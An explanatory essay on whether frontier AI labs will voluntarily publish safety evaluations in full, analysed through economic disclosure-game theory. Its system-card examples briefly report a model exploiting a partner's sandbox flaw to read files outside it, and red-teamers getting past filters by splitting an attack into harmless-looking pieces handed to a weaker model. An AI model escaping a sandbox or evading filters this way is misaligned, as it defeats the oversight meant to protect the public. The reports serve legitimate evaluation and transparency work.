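# Whether AI labs will voluntarily disclose their safety evaluations in full

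## What labs publish about safety tests, and how disclosure can be selective

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They test each model before they release it. Some tests measure how well the model writes software or solves mathematics problems. Others check whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, whether it deceives its users, and whether its protections against misuse work. Labs publish many of the results, usually in a long report released with the model. Laws in California and the European Union now require them to report some safety information, but the labs still choose most of the tests and much of what they publish about them.

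Whether AI labs will ever voluntarily publish their safety evaluations in full is an open question. Some people expect disclosure to become complete, some expect it to stay selective, and some think only a law can make it complete. Weighing these views requires knowing what the labs test and how much of it outsiders get to see.

### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, misbehaves, or resists misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, contains examples of all three. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 is the version on general sale and has extra filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and goes to vetted users.

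Anthropic worked with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to test for a dangerous capability: turning known bugs into attacks. The model receives 50 categories of crash from Firefox 147, whose flaws Mozilla has since patched, and a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine without the browser's outer defences. It has to find a usable bug and write an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another directory. The model gets five attempts at each category, for a total of 250 trials. Each trial scores 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control and 1 for a full exploit. Mythos 5.1 produced 245 full exploits, compared with 221 for its predecessor, Mythos 5, and 131 for Claude Opus 5.

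An alignment test measures what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, one AI model acts as an investigator. It takes a scenario from a list of about 2,100, simulates the user and the tools, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving the user, ignoring explicit constraints or helping with fraud. Each tested model goes through about 4,100 sessions. The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, relevant or not, so the absolute numbers are hard to interpret and Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5.

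To test its safeguards, Anthropic hired an outside testing company, Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on publicly documented vulnerabilities. The testers got no working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they got one by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces and letting a weaker model supply the critical steps.

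### Inside a system card

Labs publish these results in a system card, a report released with a model that describes its tests, results and safeguards. Some labs call it a model card. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, uses "model card" for a document describing one model and "system card" for one describing a whole system built from several. In practice, labs now use both names for much the same thing. The documents have grown long. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, counted roughly 476,000 words across 22 of them.

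The September card runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, from catastrophic risk to what Anthropic calls model welfare. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. Much of the card is numbers, some of them unflattering. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of clearly harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for Opus 5. Anthropic also reports that in one of thousands of trials during external testing, the model exploited a flaw in a partner's sandbox and read files outside it.

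The most important conclusions are judgments, so readers can assess the reasons for them but can't recompute them from the scores. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold called CB-1 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one, CB-2, for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to make novel weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third gave it zero. Based on this evidence, Anthropic concludes that it should treat the model as having CB-1 abilities, and that the model falls short of CB-2 because it rarely has novel ideas and shows poor strategic judgment. Anthropic also relies on judgment when it rates the risk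 of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". It raised that rating from "very low" in August 2026, after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made it less certain.

Published safety reports can also omit evidence. Anthropic tracks how far AI is speeding up its own research, but it has redacted many of those measures from its public risk report as sensitive. It summarises cases in which the model fell short of human researchers but does not quote them. METR, an outside evaluator, contributed an assessment that draws partly on a source it is not allowed to disclose. METR also says it did not set out to verify whether the model stayed under Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic has also stopped running its older automated tests of AI research ability, because recent models beat the best human baselines, and has retired a cybersecurity benchmark for a similar reason.

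Anthropic gave an older model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and asked it whether the card's alignment section was a fair summary. The model called the draft accurate, with reservations about "selection rather than accuracy". Staff had grouped the sandbox incident with two other observations that the card covers only in aggregate, and the list of the audit's blind spots left out some that staff had identified. Anthropic agreed with the broad conclusions, but replied that it needed third-party approval to describe the two observations and considered neither as concerning as the published incident. A review by the company's own model is a weak independent check, but it shows how a report can be accurate in every statement and still depend on what someone chose to include.

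Anthropic mentions all of these gaps itself, so a careful reader at least knows where they are, which isn't the case when a lab leaves something out without saying so.

### Who reads the results

Customers have the most immediate use for safety evaluations. A company about to give a model access to its email or code can choose another supplier, restrict what the model may do, or add its own controls. It often has little information to base that decision on. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that teams may fall back on partial documentation or third-party analysis. Some customers do their own testing, as those with early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did.

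Investors might take a bad result as a sign of coming delays, lawsuits or lost sales. Regulators might respond with an inquiry or a new rule. They may also receive information nobody else does, since some disclosures can go to government in confidence, as NTIA points out. Rivals can borrow a test or a safeguard, or use a poor score in their own marketing. Labs sometimes treat each other as a separate audience. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy that seems to promise substantial detail to fellow members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The public also gets evaluation results, except what the company considers hazardous or commercially sensitive.

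Few people will read 200 pages, so most of the public relies on commentators. For example, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes through the September card and concentrates on what has changed. Voters and journalists may then put pressure on a lab or a government. The public also includes people who want to know which attacks work.

A lab can brief a regulator privately, but anyone can see the figures it publishes. A figure that reassures customers may also help attackers or alarm investors.

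### Why capability scores make better advertising

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover matters such as safety and fairness, remains sparse. AI News notes that most entries in the report's table of responsible-AI benchmarks are empty, and that only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of them. The table overstates the gap because it leaves out safety tests that labs design themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of risks as well as capabilities, but say little about their methods.

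A capability score measures something the buyer is paying for, and it puts products on a common scale, which matters when they perform similarly. In one ranking based on human votes, the gap among the top four models has fallen from 97 points in 2023 to fewer than 25 now, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The press can also report such scores directly. When Fable 5.1 was released, TechSpot reported its score of 55.8% on a coding benchmark, up from 42% for Fable 5, and warned readers that the figures came from the company itself.

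Safety results are hard to use in marketing. The 245 exploits out of 250 would impress a security team but worry a regulator. They also don't describe what most customers get, since Fable 5.1 passes flagged cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model. Strong safeguards don't appeal to customers whose harmless work they block, and Anthropic acknowledges that its filters will keep blocking some. A clean result also depends on how thoroughly testers searched. People can see the solution when a model solves a problem, but if testers find no way past a safeguard in 74 hours, someone with 740 hours might still find one.

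Safety also benefits people who never buy the product. A customer who wants help with spreadsheets gains little, as a customer, from a model's refusal to help a stranger make a weapon.

### Four ways to be selective

Selective disclosure means publishing favourable results and withholding the others, delaying them or reporting them vaguely. A lab can do this through four decisions, and it may also make each one for reasons other than looking good.

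A lab decides whether to report its safety tests at all. Campsie and colleagues note that Grok 4.6 was the first model in xAI's Grok series to come with extensive documentation. Labs publish system cards when they release models, so a model kept for internal use normally doesn't get one. Labs can still report on such models elsewhere, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 risk report, which discusses two models it has no plans to release.

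A lab decides which tests to report. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half. A lab can also cherry-pick within a single test. It may have scores for early and late snapshots of a model, with and without safeguards, under dozens of different prompts, and it can report only the favourable ones. Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out the most a model can do during a test. A lab that wanted a reassuring score could test a model that still refuses dangerous requests. For some of its biology tests, Anthropic used a version of the model with its refusals trained away, because refusals would have lowered the score and made the model look less dangerous than it was.

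A lab decides when to report its safety results. The September card came out with the model, after Anthropic had already decided to launch. Cards can also come out after the model, or change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a list of mostly small corrections dated two days after its release. A late result is less useful to a customer who has already built a product on a model than to one who is still choosing.

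A lab also decides how much detail to give. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety sections that contain only a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", with no test protocol or observed failures. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, warn that selective or obscure reporting can make even a rigorous evaluation misleading. Outsiders seldom have a second account to compare with the lab's. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Labs do have legitimate reasons to withhold detail, however. Full transcripts would help outsiders verify a dangerous-capability test, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that they might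 also reveal hazardous information. One compromise is to publish the transcripts with the hazardous parts redacted.

### The disclosure game

Economists study choices like these with a disclosure game, a model in which an informed party, the sender, chooses what evidence to show an audience. The audience then acts on what it sees and on what is missing. Here the sender is the lab, and the audience might be a customer.

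Suppose the lab has measured how often testers break its safeguards, and call the result *x*, a share between 0 and 100%. Only the lab knows *x*. It can publish *x* or say nothing, but it cannot publish a different number, because the game assumes hard evidence, which a sender can withhold but not fake. The customer then tries to estimate *x* accurately and decides whether to buy, while the lab wants that estimate to be low.

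If the lab publishes its result, *x*, the customer's estimate is *x*. If it publishes nothing, the customer has to work out which results a lab would withhold and average over them. The lab, in turn, has to guess what the customer will infer from silence before deciding whether to publish.

Real cards only partly fit this picture. The count of 245 exploits comes close to hard evidence, since someone with the same model, bugs and set-up could repeat the test. A rating of "low" does not, because no test could show it to be false. Publishing a result can also carry a disclosure cost, which is any loss to the lab other than from what the result reveals about its safety, such as giving away a trade secret or a useful hint to attackers. The simple game also assumes that the customer knows a result exists. Often nobody outside the lab knows, which is called uncertain possession. An empty cell in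 Stanford's table may mean that the lab ran the benchmark and disliked the score, or that it never ran the benchmark.

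## The case that disclosure will become complete

People who expect full disclosure can start from a theorem that in the simple disclosure game, the lab ends up revealing everything, even if it doesn't want to. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, established this result. Grossman studied a seller who knows more than the buyer about a product, and Milgrom studied a salesman who chooses which facts to show a customer. Buyers read silence as bad news, so every seller except the worst chooses to disclose. Economists call this process unraveling.

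### A worked example

Suppose five labs have tested their safeguards and scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, where a higher score means safer. Customers know the five scores but not which lab has which. Each lab can prove its score or say nothing, and each wants customers to rate it as highly as possible.

If nobody publishes, customers can't tell the labs apart and value each at the average, 60. This undervalues the labs with 80 and 100, so they publish. Customers now know that the three silent labs have 20, 40 and 60, and value each at the average, 40. The lab with 60 had nothing to gain from publishing before, but now it gains 20 points. Once it publishes, customers value the two remaining silent labs at 30 each, so the lab with 40 publishes too.

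| Scores of the silent labs | Value customers put on a silent lab | Labs that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | none |

The worst lab gets a rating of 20 whether it publishes or not, because customers can work out its score. They therefore end up knowing all five labs' scores.

These steps don't have to take any time. Customers who think the problem through go straight to the last row, and labs that expect such customers publish at once.

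The same reasoning works against vague claims. Grossman imagines a box of up to 100 apples, which the seller labels "at least six". The buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Similarly, if a lab reports that testers broke its safeguards in fewer than 10% of attempts, it should expect customers to assume the figure is just under 10%.

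Grossman chose a setting that favours concealment. His seller has no competitors, will never meet the buyer again and has no reputation to protect. He considers the competitive case fairly obvious, since good sellers will want to set themselves apart from bad ones, and finds it remarkable that a monopolist discloses as well. Buyers need no experience with the seller, because they can ask what kind of seller would gain by withholding information. The argument therefore doesn't depend on labs being public-spirited, or even on there being more than one of them, but it does depend on their not lying. Grossman distinguishes laws against lying from laws that force a seller to disclose.

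### The general proof

Suppose that labs with several different scores all stay silent, and customers value each of them at the group's average score. At least one of these labs scored above the average and would do better by publishing, so it would not stay silent. The silent labs must therefore all have the same score, and it must be the lowest possible one. Otherwise a lab with a lower score could also stay silent and look better than it is.

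Milgrom's proof also covers vague reports and sellers with many pieces of evidence. Let *θ* be the quality of the product, *x* the evidence the seller holds and *r*(*x*) the report the seller chooses to make. The seller could always have shown everything, so the chosen report must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high:

E[*θ* | *r*(*x*)] ≥ E[*θ* | *x*] for every *x*.

Both sides average to E[*θ*], the average quality, over all possible evidence. So if the left side is never smaller than the right, the two must be equal everywhere. In other words, buyers are right on average, so if they never underrate a seller, they can't overrate one either.

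Milgrom rules out one odd outcome, in which the buyer decides to ignore whatever the salesman says and the salesman therefore says nothing useful, by requiring the buyer to act on any report that bears on the purchase. Full disclosure is then the only stable outcome. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) explains the general reason, which is that in these games any group that withholds information together includes someone who would do better by disclosing it.

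### Five conditions

The proof rests on five conditions, and AI labs meet some of them better than others.

Unraveling requires the audience to know that the lab holds the result. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify even a seller's claim to have nothing more to report. Jiang (2019) notes in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* that unraveling fails in models where the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender can't prove a lack of it. Frontier labs partly meet this condition because many say in advance what they will test, and some say what they will publish. In 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored companies' commitments to share evaluation results at between 0% and 77%. Anthropic scored highest, OpenAI and Microsoft each got 64%, and Google DeepMind, which had made no commitment to publish results, got 43%.

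Contracts with outside assessors could narrow the uncertainty further. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a possible agreement that would let a developer block publication of the assessors' findings, but the public would still learn the assessment's purpose and dates. Customers would then know that findings existed and could draw their own conclusions if the developer withheld them.

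The lab also has to be able to prove the result. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. System cards contain both kinds of statement. Grossman shows that a warranty can replace proof when a seller can't prove quality directly. The seller promises to pay if the product fails, and buyers treat anything less than full coverage as a sign that the seller expects failures. A lab could in principle offer to compensate customers for damage its model does. Grossman was surprised that sellers didn't use warranties more.

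The argument for full disclosure assumes that publishing is free. Grossman says his theorem does not hold when disclosure is costly, and asks readers to treat his policy conclusion with "extreme caution". Writing up a test costs little compared with training a frontier model, but losing a trade secret may cost a lab much more than the write-up.

The argument works only if silence makes the audience suspicious. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". If customers in the worked example had kept valuing silent labs at 60, the labs with 20 and 40 could have stayed silent and been treated as average indefinitely.

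Finally, the argument requires that a lab always gain by seeming safer. Ali and colleagues point out that Grossman and Milgrom both assume a sender who wants to push the audience's beliefs in one direction. That isn't always true of AI labs, since a high exploit count can attract security teams.

In economic models where one of these conditions fails, disclosure is often incomplete. Someone who expects full disclosure from AI labs can still argue that the conditions are getting easier to meet, as outside assessors check more results and customers learn what to ask for.

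### Why the market might reward candour

The argument about AI labs adds commercial pressure to the theorem, and its best-known advocate is Anthropic. In announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2026) describes a "race to the top", or competition in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them. It had hoped that the original policy, from September 2023, would lead rivals to adopt similar ones, which might become industry standards or shape laws. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the way Anthropic competes in the market can set off such a race.

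Business customers are the most obvious source of pressure. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, says in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. The article reports that more than 300,000 startups, developers and companies use Claude. Fortune uses the heading "Safety leads to sales" in an article that says Anthropic has established itself as the AI company for business. A company that lets a model handle its files will bear some of the loss if the model misbehaves, so it has a reason to ask for test results and to distrust a supplier that won't show any. Anthropic's sales are consistent with this argument but don't prove it, since many of those customers may have chosen Claude because it writes good code.

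A reputation for caution may also attract consumers. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon, and suggests that putting competition ahead of safety may not win customers. But those customers were responding to a public dispute, which is much easier to follow than a table of test results. In the same article, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argues that all the labs give in to their incentives.

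Labs also compete for staff. *Two Anthropics*, an analysis by the commentator Dubach, summarises Anthropic's strategy as based on the idea that a lab at the frontier can publish its safety practices and hire the best alignment researchers more easily than one that has fallen behind. If those researchers care how a lab treats bad results, a secretive lab will find it harder to recruit them.

Insurers could demand results too. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, recount that in 1894 the National Board of Fire Underwriters set up a bureau that tested electrical devices for a fee and reported on their safety. The bureau, which later became Underwriters Laboratories, gave makers of good products a way to stand out. Many American health insurers likewise refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals without the right credentials. An insurer covering damage done by AI systems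 could similarly ask for safety evaluations. These precedents show that private pressure can produce testing and disclosure without a law, though Dranove and Jin also conclude from their survey of the evidence that voluntary disclosure often remains incomplete.

### How one lab's practice becomes the norm

Competition could also make labs more open by leading them to copy one another. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the transcript of a 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalls that Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy and that the others followed within months. He says that Anthropic often led on such matters and sometimes followed when a rival did something better. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks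 by early 2026. Anthropic also reports that some companies now use filters similar to its own against biological weapons work.

Anthropic has since made some of this rivalry part of its policy. It promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they work better than its own and it can match them at similar cost. Williams and Freund welcome the promise as support for a race to the top and encourage other companies to copy it. A similar promise about disclosure would commit a lab to reporting any type of result that a rival had started to report.

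In *AI Model Facts*, an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault also thinks AI companies might compete to offer the most helpful information about their models, and that rivals might imitate Anthropic's disclosures or try to improve on them. He points to search and social media companies, which began publishing reports on how they moderate content and what data they give to governments. He opposes many of the reporting duties that lawmakers have proposed, because large companies can absorb the cost more easily than startups. He would require only a short fact sheet for each base model, with items such as its release date and perhaps its scores on standard benchmarks.

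Safety frameworks have spread among AI labs, but it is harder to establish why. Imitation could explain why the frameworks look alike, but Dubach argues that pressure from regulators, which all the labs faced, could explain it too. Labs can also imitate each other in weakening their commitments. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return.

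Anthropic itself does not rely on the market to keep labs transparent. Its *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) called for a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, partly because companies could otherwise withdraw their voluntary disclosures as models become more powerful. Amodei has also written that transparency laws and similar measures are not enough. The "race to the top" is mainly a claim about safeguards. It implies complete disclosure only when combined with Grossman and Milgrom's argument that a lab with good safeguards will want to prove it, and that its rivals will then have to show their own results.

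### Why current disclosure might be unraveling in progress

Some labs already publish far more detail than any law requires. Anthropic says it does so with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it grades its own progress. It also publishes a 200-page system card and, every three to six months, a Risk Report explaining why it decided to go ahead with its models. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that no other frontier company explained such decisions in a structured way. They also noted that the Risk Report's contents broadly matched what California and the European Union expect in the reports they require, so not all of this disclosure is purely voluntary.

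If unraveling occurs, labs with the most reassuring evidence should tend to publish first, which makes the others look worse, and the reluctant ones then follow. xAI's late start on extensive documentation fits this pattern, though by then reporting laws were also pushing labs to disclose.

The unflattering results in Anthropic's September card, such as the sandbox incident, are stronger evidence because an advertisement would have left them out. Under the theorem, a lab publishes even a mediocre result if its customers would otherwise assume something worse.

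Anthropic's provisions for outside review also bring the real situation closer to Milgrom's model. Reviewers see a Risk Report with few or no redactions and assess whether the redactions in the public version materially change its conclusions. This gives outsiders some way to know whether the lab has hidden anything important. But the policy requires a review only when the report is significantly redacted and the model is highly capable, which is a very high bar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has sections on redactions, external review and commitments related to competitors.

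None of this proves that disclosure is becoming complete. A safety framework mostly describes what a lab plans to do, so a dozen companies adopting frameworks is weaker evidence of unraveling than a dozen sets of published bad results would be. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* also describes two lapses in 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A defender of the theory could answer that outsiders noticed both gaps and criticised the companies for them. Sceptical customers would have gone further and assumed that the missing results were bad.

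### What this view predicts

If this view is right, labs will rarely stay silent about safety results. They are likely to fill in the empty cells in tables of safety benchmarks, and to replace broad ratings with numbers wherever they can, because customers will take a vague statement to mean the worst result consistent with it. Labs that have the right to block an outside assessor's findings are likely to use that right seldom.

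The results that labs do withhold should be their worst. If a leak, a lawsuit or an independent test revealed a withheld result with an ordinary score, that would count against the theory, because the lab could have improved its standing by publishing it.

New reporting laws should also reveal little that labs haven't already published. Grossman concluded that governments don't need to encourage disclosure when it is free, and that a broad legal duty to disclose can do harm. A seller who fears lawsuits may disclose so much irrelevant material that buyers can't find what matters.

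Above all, a lab that released a frontier model without safety results should lose customers it could have kept by publishing mediocre ones. Most labs would publish to avoid this loss, so it would be easiest to see when a lab that usually published its results did not.

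## The case that disclosure will stay selective

Unraveling can stop early if publishing costs something, if the audience isn't sure that a result exists, or if the audience only has to make a yes-or-no decision. People who expect disclosure to stay selective think all three conditions apply to AI labs. Their arguments don't require anyone to lie, and even customers who reason as carefully as Grossman's buyers don't learn every lab's result.

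The arithmetic is simplest if each lab's safety score lies between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely and a higher score meaning a safer lab. As before, each lab wants customers to rate it as highly as possible.

### When publishing has a cost

*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) and a 1983 paper by Verrecchia study sellers who have to pay to disclose. The cost, *c*, is measured here on the same scale as the score, so a cost of 0.1 cancels out a gain of 0.1 in customers' rating.

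Suppose that labs scoring below some threshold *t* stay silent. Their scores are spread evenly between 0 and *t*, so customers value each of them at *t*/2. A lab that publishes gets its score minus the cost. The lab exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

If publishing costs a lab 0.1, the worst fifth of labs, those scoring below 0.2, stay silent, and customers value each of them at 0.1. A lab that scored 0.15 would end up with 0.05 if it published, less than the 0.1 it gets by staying silent. If the cost reaches 0.5, no lab publishes.

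In the earlier example of five labs with scores from 20 to 100, the unraveling stops one step before the end if publishing takes 15 points off a lab's payoff. The lab with 60 still publishes, because 45 is better than the 40 it would get by staying silent. The lab with 40 would get only 25 by publishing, so it stays silent alongside the worst lab, and customers value both at 30.

Labs are also less likely to disclose a good score on a noisy test, because it does less to change customers' minds and so is less likely to be worth the cost. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) recounts two of Verrecchia's results: the threshold for disclosure rises with the cost of disclosure and falls as the information becomes more precise. If a test moves customers' estimates only half as far as a precise one would, a cost of 0.1 keeps 40% of labs silent instead of 20%. Safety evaluations are often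 noisy, since a clean result may only mean that the testers didn't search hard enough.

Jovanovic concluded that sellers disclose more than is good for society, and that governments should subsidise sales without disclosure rather than legislate against this kind of silence. In the simple example above, publishing mostly moves customers from one lab to another, so its cost is a loss to society. He warned that his results seemed to depend on sellers being unable to misrepresent their quality. They are also hard to apply to AI labs, whose safety evaluations matter to many people who aren't their customers.

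### Costs that only the lab knows

If every lab faced the same cost, no lab would publish a result below the threshold, but real companies often publish bad news. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, explain this by assuming that the cost varies between companies and that each company alone knows its own. A company publishes if its result, minus its cost, is worth at least as much as silence.

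Suppose half the labs can publish for free and the other half face a cost of 0.4. Customers end up valuing a silent lab at about 0.28. Labs that can publish for free then do so if they score above 0.28, and the others only if they score above 0.68. A lab that scored 0.3 may therefore publish while one that scored 0.6 stays silent. Overall, 48% of labs stay silent, compared with 40% if they all faced the average cost of 0.2. Labs that could publish for free can hide bad results by staying silent, because customers can't tell them apart from labs that face the cost.

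A lab that loses little by disclosing would publish unflattering results even if many others were withholding better ones, so the ones in Anthropic's September system card are weaker evidence of unraveling than they seemed. If a leak exposed an ordinary result that a lab had withheld, that would be evidence against the simple theory of unraveling, but not against the version in which labs lose something by disclosing.

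Bertomeu and colleagues tested their theory on 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could choose whether to forecast their earnings. The forecasts leaned towards good news but included plenty of bad news. By their estimates, a company had a 34% chance of having issued a forecast if its earnings matched analysts' expectations, and only a 38% chance if they beat expectations by one standard deviation. Final earnings are a noisy guide to what managers knew at the time, so the true effect of good news is probably larger. Even so, most of the silence seems to have had little to do with bad news. The estimated cost of disclosing was high on average, at 1.8 standard deviations of earnings, but it varied so much that it was below zero for about a third of companies, meaning that they gained something from disclosing apart from the news itself.

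### When nobody knows whether a result exists

A customer who finds no result for a test can't always tell whether the lab is hiding one or never ran the test. Bertomeu and colleagues trace the standard model of this problem to a 1985 paper by Dye and a 1988 paper by Jung and Kwon. In the model, publishing is again free, but a lab has a result only with probability *p*, and a lab that has none can't prove it.

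Suppose that labs withhold any result below *t*. Some silent labs have no result. They make up a share 1 − *p* of all labs, and the best guess about their safety is the overall average, 1/2. Other silent labs are hiding a result. They make up a share *pt* of all labs, and their average score is *t*/2. Customers can't distinguish the two groups, so they value any silent lab at the weighted average:

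*V* = [(1 − *p*) × 1/2 + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

A lab whose result is exactly at the threshold gets the same value from publishing as from silence, so *V* = *t*. Substituting this and rearranging gives

*t*² = (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)².

If *s* is the square root of 1 − *p*, taking square roots of both sides gives *t* = *s*(1 − *t*), and therefore

*t* = *s*/(1 + *s*).

| Chance that a lab holds a result | Threshold for publishing | Share of all labs that stay silent | Share of silent labs that are hiding a result |
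|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even when customers are 99% sure that a lab holds a result, labs withhold the worst 9% of results. Nine in ten silent labs are then hiding a result, but the tenth has none, and it raises the average for silent labs enough to make hiding worthwhile. The share withheld also falls slowly as customers become more certain. Cutting their doubt from 10% to 1% lowers it from 24% to 9%, and they would have to be 99.99% sure to bring it down to 1%.

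For a test that nobody suspects, *p* is close to 0 and the threshold is close to 0.5. Customers don't penalise silence because they don't notice it, so the lab publishes only if the result is better than what they already assume. A lab's ability to withhold a result without penalty therefore depends on how much outsiders know about its testing, not on how important the result is. People will notice if a lab doesn't publish the result of a biology test it promised to run, but nobody outside will know to ask about a new kind of deception that one of its researchers discovers in an unplanned experiment.

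Outsiders may also know that a lab runs tests without knowing how many. Jiang gives the example of a hedge fund that trades with its own money before it opens to outside investors. Investors don't know when the trading began, so the manager can show them only the recent returns. Even a long record might leave out earlier months, so investors never entirely stop doubting it. Some managers in Jiang's analysis leave in early losses that they could have cut, because showing nothing would look worse. A lab that tests successive versions of a model during training is in a similar position, so a few bad scores in its system card do not prove that it has included the rest.

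### When the audience only accepts or rejects

The customers in these examples adjust their rating for every small difference in score, but many real decisions are cruder. A bank either approves a model for its staff or doesn't, and a regulator either allows a release or steps in.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) shows how sellers can sell more by withholding exact figures. In the simplest version of its example, buyers accept a product only if its expected quality is at least 3/4. Sellers can't lie, but they can prove that the quality lies within a range without giving the exact figure. If all sellers gave exact figures, buyers would accept a quarter of the products. Suppose instead that every seller with a quality of 1/2 or more proves only that it is "at least 1/2". The average quality in this group is 3/4, so buyers accept all of these products.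 Sellers make twice as many sales, and buyers would have rejected half of the accepted products if they had seen their exact quality.

When the audience makes only a yes-or-no decision, even the best labs can stop at showing that they are "good enough". A seller with perfect quality gains nothing by proving more, because it already has the sale. In Grossman's example, the buyer took "at least six" apples to mean exactly six because a seller with seven would gain by saying so. In the cost and uncertain-possession examples, the best labs always published.

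The seller's best strategy gets stranger when the buyer can choose nothing, the basic product or a bundle with an add-on. If the seller earns half as much from the basic product as from the bundle, it does best by grouping products with a quality between 0.25 and 0.31 with those above 0.69. The buyer then chooses the bundle for all of them, because their average quality is high enough.

Full disclosure is also a stable outcome in these examples if buyers assume the worst about vague reports. Theory alone can't determine which outcome will occur, because that depends on what buyers have come to expect.

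Some of the most important conclusions in system cards are about whether a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 falls short of its CB-2 threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A reader who only wants to know whether the model is below the threshold may not ask how far below, so the lab may have little reason to give the exact figure. This argument is weaker when a lab sells to thousands of businesses with different standards, because each improvement in its score satisfies a few more of them and gives the lab a reason to disclose the figure.

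### What publishing costs an AI lab

These thresholds depend on how much a lab stands to lose by publishing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes the risks a lab takes when it lets outside testers examine a model. Most of these risks also apply to publication, but the paper does not measure them.

Exposing trade secrets is one such risk. If testers can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, they can infer design details such as its size. Details of the training data and methods could help competitors, and testers who work for several labs may unintentionally carry know-how between them. But the share of attacks that a safeguard blocked reveals very little of this. Trade secrecy therefore explains missing methods better than missing scores, which fits the pattern the Foundation Model Transparency Index found.

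Publishing can also help attackers, because someone who knows how a lab's filters work and where they fail can get past them more easily. Much of the harm would fall on the public, so publishing literally everything would be a bad idea. A lab can usually publish how often attacks succeeded without explaining how to repeat them. But only the lab knows how dangerous the remaining detail is, and outsiders can't easily check.

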